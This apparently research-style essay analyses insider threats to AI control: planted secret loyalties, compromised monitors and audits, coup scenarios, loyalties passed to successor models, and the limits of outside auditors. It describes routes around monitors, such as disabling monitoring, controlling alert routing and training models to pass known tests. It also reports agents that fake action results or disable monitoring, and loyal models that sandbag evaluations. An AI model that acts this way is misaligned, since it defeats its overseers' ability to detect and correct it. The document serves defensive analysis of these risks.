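| The other is compromised half of the time | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| The other is always compromised | 5% | 6.0% |

In the last row, using a second developer doesn't help. This could happen if both companies collect the same poisoned text from the internet or buy data from the same supplier. A state could also recruit an employee at each company.

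A monitor from another company may also miss more attacks, for example because it has less information about the systems it is watching. In the best case above, where the compromises are independent, replacing one of two in-house monitors with an outside one helps only if the outside monitor misses fewer than about 38% of attacks when it isn't compromised. If it misses more, the company is better off with two in-house monitors, despite the 5% chance that both are compromised.

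Monitors from different developers can also fail together if they read the same false record. METR found that agents faked the results of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. A company that wants independent monitors therefore also needs records that the agents can't change.

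Some checks don't depend on trusting another new model. One is to use an older model as a monitor. If nobody has altered it since its training ended, it can't know about an arrangement that someone devised later, though it may be too weak to understand what a newer model is doing. People can also read a random sample of the work. Even if every AI monitor is compromised, people who can recognise sabotage have a good chance of catching a model that commits it often, but they would probably miss a single act.

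## What if the people running the safeguards are the attackers?

Human review of a random sample of a model's work protects a company only if the reviewers report what they find. The argument for control assumes a hostile model and mostly honest staff, but the person who planted a goal may be running the safeguards. This is the weakest point in the claim that a goal's origin doesn't matter, because people have to keep the safeguards intact and act on what they find, and testing the model can't show whether those people are honest.

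### What each attacker can change

The table shows what attackers in different positions could probably change at a company with ordinary security. The rows for outsiders, engineers and executives are based on Banerjee and Aarne's description of their access. The other rows are inferences from what the jobs usually involve. "By order" means the attacker can demand a change but would normally need someone else to make it.

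| Attacker | Training data | Audit | Monitor | Records | Model in use | Decision to act on a warning | Conditions at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data poisoner | Public data only | No | Only through public data | No | No | No | Range, transfer |
| Single engineer | Yes, in their own area | No, but may be able to read the tests | Rarely | Perhaps their own entries | Rarely | No | Range, transfer; integrity if nobody checks their changes |
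| Member of the audit team | Rarely | Yes, in part | Rarely | Audit results | No | Can hold back a finding | Transfer, integrity, response |
| Security administrator | Perhaps, by granting access | Perhaps, by granting access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can hold back an alert | Integrity, response |
| Chief executive | By order | By order | By order | By order | By order | Yes | All four |
| Government that can compel the company | By order | By order | By order | By order | By order | Yes | All four |

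An outsider can gain an insider's advantages by stealing an insider's access. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, Chinese operatives trick employees of an AI company into giving up their login details. The operatives use this access to study the company's data filters, then publish text that will get past them.

A single engineer may be more dangerous than the job title suggests. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff work directly on training data and weights and attract less attention than executives. They also think companies probably check data for later training stages less strictly than text from the internet, because companies expect attacks from outside. But the engineer doesn't run the audit or the monitor, and other people decide how to respond to a warning. If the tests covered the behaviour the engineer planted, control should limit the harm about as well as it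 would for an accidental goal.

Someone on the audit team usually can't plant a loyalty but can help somebody who does. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says an ideal conspiracy would include both the people who shape the model's values and the people who test it. But the people who shape the model may not need the testers' help if they can read the tests, because they can then train the model to pass them.

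A security administrator is the biggest threat to the monitor. Research has shown that an attacker can compromise a monitor through its training, but an administrator may not need to, because they may also control which activity the monitor sees and who receives its alerts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring" in its systems. If AI agents can disable monitoring, an administrator presumably can too.

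A chief executive can in principle change everything in the table. Banerjee and Aarne say that senior leaders can explain unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. A better monitor does little to prevent this. Suppose that in the earlier formula, L = D × (1 − d × r), the chance of a warning, d, is 0.95. Staff have acted on every warning in 100 drills, so the company assumes that r, the chance that they respond in time, is about 1 and expects harm of 0.05D. But if a real warning about the chief executive's own plot goes to someone the chief executive can dismiss, r might be only 0.3. The expected harm is then about 0.72D, and even a perfect monitor would only reduce it to 0.7D. The company could not have learned this from the drills, because no boss wanted staff to ignore those warnings.

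### Why most insiders would need help

Most insiders can change only part of the system, and most of the people who run the rest would object to a secret plot. Even a chief executive who can order any change normally needs engineers to train the model and someone to alter the records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who has to know about the plot has an independent 20% chance of reporting it.

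| People who have to know | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

Each person's chance of speaking up isn't really independent of the others', which helps the plotters. They choose people they expect to keep quiet, and people who see colleagues stay silent may do the same. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud as one precedent for concentrated power without accountability. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, much as a disloyal model might behave well only during an audit. Engineers at the company had to build that software, and cars carrying it stayed on the road for years.

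A refusal doesn't always stop an order either. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as an example of officials refusing an instruction they thought unethical. President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, but the next official in line dismissed him the same evening. The refusals still turned the order into a public scandal, which is roughly what we would hope a whistleblower at an AI company could do.

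Plotters also risk being found out later. In the interview, Davidson says a company with a secretly loyal model couldn't be sure what tests its customers or its own employees would run, or whether it could delete every record of the training data. If a copy of the weights survives, somebody might expose the loyalty five years later with a test nobody had thought of when the company trained the model.

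An engineer, auditor or administrator who acts alone has a good chance of getting caught by safeguards that somebody else runs, but only if those safeguards work. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". An engineer's honest colleagues may therefore run such evaluations and still miss misalignment that the engineer planted.

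### How a leader could do without helpers

The coup report, which concerns AI that surpasses top human experts, describes how a leader could plant a loyalty without asking any person for help. In April 2025, the report said that secretly making a prominent model loyal would still be very difficult, partly because of the amount of technical work involved, but it argues that AI could eventually do that work.

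The route starts with openly obedient AI staff. In one of the report's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The system will then carry out orders that are unethical but legal, which could include planting a secret loyalty in the next model. Nobody needs to be planning a coup at this point, and the managers may only want a productive workforce.

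The leader then needs better AI than everyone else has. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer employees use the best ones. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access as an exception, saying it would save time or reduce legal risk. Once AI can do the research, human researchers may no longer need the best model for their work.

This could let the leader hide a loyalty from the company's own staff. Auditors increasingly rely on AI to question models and read training data. If their AI is much weaker than the one that designed the loyalty, they may have no tool that can find it. This gap could grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone will produce as much progress as three years did before. If so, staff whose best model is four months old could be as far behind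 the leader as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

A leader can also limit what the auditors see by refusing access to the model's internals or training data on grounds of security or trade secrets. The leader could tell a loyal model to do badly on capability tests so that the staff don't realise how far ahead the leader's AI is.

Even with better AI, a planted loyalty might be detected. The coup report acknowledges that detection methods will improve too, and that planting a loyalty might require training so unusual that it is easy to spot in the data. But staff could find that evidence only if the leader's obedient AI workforce hadn't replaced the data before they asked for it.

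The report combines these steps in a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised US government AI project set up in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will weaponise his technology, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

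Reeves doesn't start out wanting a catastrophe and probably thinks he is preventing one. This is another reason to doubt Anthropic's argument that people's self-interest makes engineered misalignment unlikely.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggests that fear of the model itself might stop such a leader. Anyone who plants a well-hidden loyalty has shown that the model can hide its goals, so it might also be hiding something from them. Davidson isn't convinced, because the model may only be able to pass tests it was trained to pass, and the leader can keep better tests in reserve. But he concedes that anyone planning a coup would want to push their AI into the military faster than rival companies do, and that a leader who worried about misalignment might hesitate. I think this offers some protection, but it would be strange for a company to rely on the attacker's caution.

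### Would AI staff object?

AI systems could refuse to help the attackers, as human colleagues might. The coup report recommends rules requiring AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties, and says a company's existing models might detect and oppose the first attempt. If AI systems reliably refused and reported the attempt to someone independent, a leader would gain much less by replacing people with them.

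In the table above, each extra person adds another chance that somebody reports the plot. Extra copies of one model add very little to that chance, because they will mostly react to the same request in the same way.

A leader can also find out in advance what a model will do. Sounding out a human colleague is dangerous because the colleague may report it, but a leader with unmonitored access to a model can keep rephrasing a request. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting the model to cooperate, the chance that at least one of 100 works is about 63%. The coup report makes a similar point about heads of state, who could ask an AI adviser whether military systems are loyal enough to support a coup. Coups are risky today partly because plotters can't be sure who will join them.

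Even a model that would refuse an illegitimate request may fail to recognize one. The coup report says it seems hard to distinguish an illegitimate request for a disloyal model from one made for legitimate research on audits. A human employee might know that the chief executive has never worked on audits and wonder about the sudden interest, but a model may have no information beyond the request.

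There is also some evidence that current models side with the boss. The tilted investment recommendations in *Loyalty Capture* are much less serious than helping with a coup, and the study makes no claims about the models' intentions. But the results suggest that a company can't assume its AI staff will side with the organisation against the person giving the orders.

### How a loyalty could reach later models

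An internal model with a planted loyalty can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, because if it helps build the next model, it can pass the loyalty on. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI agents that write research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal, which is the set of scores used in training to mark which answers were good. A loyal model doing these jobs would have a lot of influence over what its successor learns. It could also help run the successor's audit and report that nothing is wrong.

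Pistillo and colleagues, who worry mainly about accidental misalignment, call this process a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned model is more capable than the one before. The cycle would work in much the same way for a planted loyalty, except that a leader could help by ordering the models to continue.

The coup report argues that passing a loyalty on should be much easier than creating it. Honest models might expose the first attempt, but once loyal models do the development work, they would help with later attempts. A company's AI workforce might consist of copies of one loyal model, or of many different-looking systems that the same loyal AI researchers designed. In the second case, the company's models would be much less independent as checks on one another than they seem.

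Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest checkers have an independent 30% chance of noticing each transfer from one model to the next. The chance that a loyalty gets through five transfers unnoticed is

0.7^5 ≈ 17%

If loyal models take over the checking after two transfers, and never report anything, the chance is instead

0.7^2 = 49%

and it stays at 49% however many more generations follow. A company therefore needs to catch a loyalty while independent people or models still do the checking. An audit just before a public release may come too late, because the released model could be several generations removed from the original tampering, and its predecessors may have helped it prepare for the audit.

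A loyalty could also change as models pass it on to other models. Each model would teach its own understanding of what the principal wants, and small errors could add up. The principal might end up with models that serve a distorted version of the original goal, and would have to rely on those same models to discover the distortion. This would harm the principal without making anyone else much safer.

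### How many people still check the work?

Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected AI companies' published figures on how much of their research they have handed over to AI. They are concerned about misaligned agents rather than human attackers, but the figures also give some idea of how many colleagues an attacker would have to get past.

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour.

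People see very little of this activity directly. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that this is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions go to a person for review. All these figures come from voluntary reports, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

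The review may still be good despite such low numbers, because most transcripts are harmless and good filters would send people the right ones. But people see only what the filters select, so whoever controls the filters largely controls what people know. Random sampling would avoid this problem but would need far more readers. If one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, people who read 50 random transcripts a week would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of them in a year.

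It is also unclear how well human review works. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review alerts. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. So neither company has published a good estimate of r, even for honest staff. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. A much larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Reading 5,000 alerts at 50 transcripts a week would take almost two years, though a company would presumably find more readers in an emergency.

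According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most important decisions, including whether to approve a release or a major training run. This is reassuring about accidental misalignment, because a disloyal model can't yet approve its own release, but much less so about planted goals, because these people have the most power to override the safeguards. As AI takes over the work below them, fewer employees will be in a position to notice that something is wrong.

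Companies also have a commercial reason to remove the remaining checks. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. At that point, there would be very little reason to expect colleagues to object, unless the company has kept people in the process to do so.

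### When the attacker acts openly

A head of state may not need to hide anything. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. A government might demand a company's best model on grounds of national security, or insist that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Company staff who dislike these demands would have no secret to expose.

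In one scenario in Forethought's report, the military trains AI-controlled robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots would therefore obey an illegal order that helps with a coup. An alignment audit might find nothing wrong with them, because they have no hidden objective and behave as their specification allows. Auditors can detect a difference between what a model does and what its developers intended, but that doesn't help if the attacker set those intentions.

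Control has a similar problem. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards limit harm as the company defines it, and a government that can compel the company may be able to change the definition. It might also forbid the company from blocking certain orders. The model could then help someone take power even though the safeguards worked as they did in the tests.

A government could also order a company to plant a loyalty in its AI and threaten to prosecute anyone who talks about it. If the threat reduced each employee's chance of reporting the plot from 20% to 5%, the chance that ten employees all kept quiet would rise from 11% to 60%.

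The leader of a company has a harder task than a head of state, because the military is a separate organisation with its own defences. Davidson points out that a general-purpose model probably wouldn't control every drone and robot directly. A model loyal to the leader would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems so that they all remained under the leader's control, and military contractors might notice flaws in the designs. The military already has reason to look for such flaws, because it worries about foreign spies at AI companies. But Davidson thinks control of 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

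The coup report accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It argues that safeguards would still reduce the risk substantially, partly because some are outside any one person's control, and partly because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity for a coup may never seriously consider one.

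## Can outside auditors and divided authority solve the insider problem?

A company can stop most insiders by ensuring nobody controls the whole process alone. This works much less well against a chief executive or a government, who can give orders to everyone involved. Outside auditors are supposed to cover those cases, but so far they mostly work on terms the companies set, and none of the arrangements announced by November 2026 clearly requires them to look for planted goals.

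### What each remedy stops

The table compares seven remedies. The ratings are judgements, because hardly anyone has tested these remedies against a real insider at an AI company.

| Remedy | Works best against | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people approve each change to training | Single engineer | Outside data poisoner; chief executive who picks the approvers | Slower research |
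| Records that no one person can alter | Security administrator | Anyone who can enter false information in the first place | Storage and extra security |
| Proof that the model in use is the audited one | Security administrator | Anyone who planted the goal before the audit | A new check after every update |
| Monitor from an independent supplier | Security administrator | Chief executive who can end the contract | Outsiders see confidential work |
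| Government red teams | Outside data poisoner, single engineer | The government itself | Officials learn the company's weaknesses |
| Whistleblowing | Chief executive who needs helpers | Anyone who acts alone | Leaks and false accusations |
| Buying from several vendors | Any attacker inside one vendor | Government that can compel them all | Duplicate contracts and testing |

Forethought recommends that several people review all the code used to develop a model, and that different human teams control different stages of the work even after AI could do all of it. Review is weaker when engineers choose their own reviewers. If one employee in 50 would approve anything an engineer friend wrote, that engineer has a 2% chance of getting them as a randomly assigned reviewer, but could ask for them if allowed to choose.

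Reviews also take time. If a company makes 1,000 changes to its training code and data in a week, and each review takes half an hour, it needs more than 12 full-time reviewers. The company will be tempted to have AI review the changes instead, and a disloyal model might then approve the ones that make its successor disloyal.

Anthropic has planned some controls of this kind since 2024. Its safety policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists multi-person approval and temporary permissions for access to model weights. Their stated purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, but an employee who can't copy the weights may still be able to change the training data. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard at the time had to stop.

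Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a much higher standard for AI that can automate research. The controls for such AI should work against every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO". Developers should also make a strong argument that nobody has trained their models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

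### Records that nobody can quietly change

A company can make its records hard to alter by linking the entries. It calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

Fₙ = H(record n, Fₙ₋₁)

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if the input changes. An administrator who edits entry 500 therefore changes the fingerprint of that entry and every later one. If an outside organisation keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, the administrator can't hide the edit, even with full control of the company's computers. The outside organisation doesn't need to see the records.

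The fingerprints protect an entry only once it exists. If an engineer labels poisoned conversations as ordinary data from a trusted supplier, the fingerprints will preserve that false record. They also can't show that the company recorded everything.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state. It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and for training data that doesn't fit its published values for its models. This is the closest thing in the policy to a search for planted goals. However, whoever controls the AI that searches the logs could make it overlook some of the logs.

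An outside monitor would help because a company administrator couldn't secretly weaken it, and it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the company's own monitor. But the company still decides which activity the outside monitor sees. A chief executive could exempt one project, and the monitor's supplier might never know that the project exists.

### Tests, whistleblowers and competing vendors

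Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise red team exercises. Teams from the intelligence agencies would test the security of AI companies' systems, and private security companies would try to poison frontier models. The results would be much better evidence than a company's own opinion that its models are hard to tamper with. A thorough exercise would also check whether staff obey an improper order that seems to come from the chief executive, but a company would probably run that test only if the chief executive agreed.

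Whistleblowers are most useful against leaders, who can override most other safeguards but usually need other people's help. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Employees can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient has to be a board member. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, although Anthropic has a separate, more detailed policy on reporting.

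As AI replaces employees, fewer people will be in a position to blow the whistle. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts could replace some of the protection that whistleblowers provide, but the systems would raise false alarms, and a leader who controls their training could remove the behaviour.

A customer can protect itself by buying from several vendors, but this also gives attackers more targets. If each of three vendors has an independent 2% chance of selling a compromised model, a customer who uses all three has a 5.9% chance of buying at least one. That added risk is worth taking if the uncompromised models can outvote or replace the bad one, but not if one flaw in one system is enough to cause the harm, such as by letting a spy into a network.

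### Is the model in use the one that passed?

A company that checks its running model against a stored fingerprint has to protect the fingerprint too. An administrator who can replace the model might also be able to replace the fingerprint if there is only one copy. Forethought recommends saving it in several safe places.

Someone also has to calculate the fingerprint of the model that is running. If an auditor asks the company's servers for it, an administrator could make them return the approved fingerprint regardless of which model is running. The auditor would have to calculate it directly on the machines, or rely on hardware that reports what it is running and that the company can't reprogram. A government department that runs the model on its own computers could do the check without trusting the company, as long as it got the approved fingerprint from the auditor.

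Asking the running model some questions and comparing its answers with those of the audited copy would probably miss a narrow loyalty, though it would take less work. It would probably miss it because the loyal models Lamerton and Roger built were almost indistinguishable from the originals in ordinary conversation.

An exact fingerprint has the opposite problem, because every legitimate update changes it too. A company that updates its model every week would need 52 audits a year, or would have to trust that the updates are harmless. The fingerprint also has to cover the model's instructions, because an attacker could try to change its behavior there without changing the weights. xAI tried to stop Grok 4 from consulting Elon Musk's views the same way, by adding a line to its instructions.

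### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented examples of outside review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed a small team the full report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. The process lasted about two months.

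The public version left out details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations and how its internal research is going. METR saw these passages and agreed with removing them. An outsider would need the details about filtering and training to judge how easily someone could plant a goal, but those details would also help an attacker plant one. Showing them only to a reviewer seems like a reasonable compromise.

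METR's questions led to at least one important correction. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had to take Anthropic's word for other things. It sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic answered, but METR can't publish the answers. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into newer models. Anthropic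 reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

In its list, METR didn't ask Anthropic to confirm that nobody had planted a goal. The closest item was that the model had not been through training meant to silently reduce a dangerous capability. Several others were about what the company knew, such as whether there were any "known reasons" to think that test results were misleading. These questions are useful when a company may be hiding something, but they are bad for finding an employee who is hiding something from the company, because the company would answer honestly and still be wrong.

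METR did make one complaint that bears on planted goals, which was that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to poison the training data of future models. It said the difficulty depends heavily on the company's precautions, and that without any, current systems might be capable of such sabotage. The same precautions determine what a human attacker could do.

When METR (2026) later reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again saw an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are very weak evidence against a planted goal that waits for a particular moment. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that the public couldn't see and received answers to more than two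 dozen questions. These reviews are useful, but they mainly test whether Anthropic's argument fits its evidence, which is not the same as inspecting the weights or the training data for signs of tampering.

### Who can order a review at Anthropic?

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic has to get a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model can automate AI research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

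Since 29 April 2026, the Trust, a governance body separate from Anthropic's management, can also request a review when neither condition holds. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it has to consult the board and get the Trust's approval. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there.

The Trust's power over the review is probably the policy's strongest protection against a disloyal chief executive, who can neither refuse the review nor choose the reviewer alone. However, The Next Web and thezvi both noted in commentary on the August risk report that the Trust had not used this power. The Trust also relies on company briefings to learn when something is wrong, and the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust.

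Reviewers get the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days. It expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. The policy gives them no right to inspect weights, training data or access logs. They must say whether they disagree with the report's key claims. One key claim in the August report was that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, so a reviewer of that report would have had to consider planted goals, but only by judging Anthropic's argument about them.

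At least 200 Anthropic employees get the final unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic made the redacted text available to its technical employees in general (Anthropic, 2025). Such wide circulation makes it hard for leaders to publish something that many employees know is false. If each of 200 readers had an independent 5% chance of noticing a false statement and reporting it, at least one of them almost certainly would. If only three of them knew enough to notice, each with the same 5% chance, the chance that anyone would report it falls to 14%. Readers also won't learn about a planted goal from the report if the people who wrote it don't know about the goal.

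### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Such evaluators could look at training records themselves instead of relying on a report, so they could in principle find evidence of tampering.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and Anthropic would pay for it. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

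METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks better. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They won't see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture, but Anthropic's staff can tell them almost anything else. METR will publish its analysis, which Anthropic can't block, though it can ask METR to remove a few predefined categories of information.

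OpenAI's 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, and more than METR and a colleague from another nonprofit had during the six days they spent on site investigating the Hugging Face attack.

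But the assessors don't have an employee's access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the pilots are short and don't include access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, one stage in the training of a model. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a goal that an attacker planted at another stage would be outside its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, not of the models' training data.

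Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the task closest to a search for planted goals. A team of six has four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and control. That would include a secretly loyal model that tampered with its successor's training, but might not include a coding agent that put flaws only into customers' software.

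In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything substantial, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

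This restriction matters a lot if the attacker is a leader. If five of 500 employees knew about the tampering, assessors who spoke to 20 employees at random would have about an 18% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the attacker chose the 20, the chance would be close to zero.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three of them in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now scared to speak up. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the firings may well make an employee who discovers a planted loyalty hesitate to contact an assessor.

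Apollo has some protection against a company that wants to bury its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something an employee said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that something is missing, though they might not know what.

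### The accord and audit laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI presents its four assessments partly as a way to keep this promise. No uniform rules govern the evaluators, so in practice each company can choose its evaluators and negotiate what they see.

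| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can inspect | Must the auditor look for planted goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The nearly complete risk report, plus answers to questions | Only by judging the report's claims |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what the company's own risk team sees | Not among the reported tasks |
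| Four assessors inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, data and records within an agreed scope | No, though Apollo might find some |
| White House accord | In practice, each company | Whatever the company agrees to | Not in the reported terms |

A law could remove some of the companies' discretion over audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 also concerns AI auditors. A legal duty would stop a chief executive from cancelling an audit. It would do much less about planted goals if the company could still choose a friendly auditor, or if the auditor only checked that the company had followed its published procedures, because a company can follow every procedure while one of its engineers poisons the data. Anthropic already commissions this kind of procedural review about once a year.

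Public officials have also tried to get information directly. In August, Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for logs of several incidents in which its models had hacked other organisations. He complained in a letter of 2 September that the company had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he says were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He may get more information than Casar did, because a court can order a company to hand over records. But a lawsuit normally comes after something has visibly gone wrong, and a well-planted goal may show no sign until it has done its damage.

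### What outside review cannot fix

An attacker could recruit an auditor. Only a few organisations do this work, and METR has roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one disloyal METR employee could affect audits of both companies. An auditor with deep access is also another insider who can learn how the defences work.

The auditor's tools could be compromised too. If someone had planted a loyalty in the OpenAI model that METR used to analyse the Hugging Face attack, honest auditors might have passed on deliberately false findings. Even without a planted loyalty, the model's analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators.

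For now, a weak auditor is probably a bigger problem than a disloyal one. If an honest audit would catch 20% of planted goals, a 5% chance that the auditor is compromised only lowers this to 19%. Disloyalty matters more if audits become good at finding planted goals, because attackers will then have more reason to recruit an auditor. It also matters more if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, because recruiting people is a routine part of its work.

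A model can change after the auditors leave. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with information up to 30 days old. If someone altered a model just after the cut-off date, almost seven months could pass before a report covered the change. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks, but a replacement with the same abilities and a new loyalty wouldn't appear to meet either condition. Only continuous checks of the running model would close this gap.

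If the state is the attacker, it could choose the auditor, order it to keep quiet, or keep it out on grounds of national security. It could also compel every vendor in the country to cooperate, so buying from several of them wouldn't help. Forethought proposes dividing authority within the state as well, by giving information about powerful AI to independent expert bodies and to the legislature, including several members from each major party. Ideally, it would also have allied governments help oversee any single national AI project. An auditor in an allied country would be much harder to silence, but a government that planned to misuse its military AI would have a strong reason to keep that auditor out.
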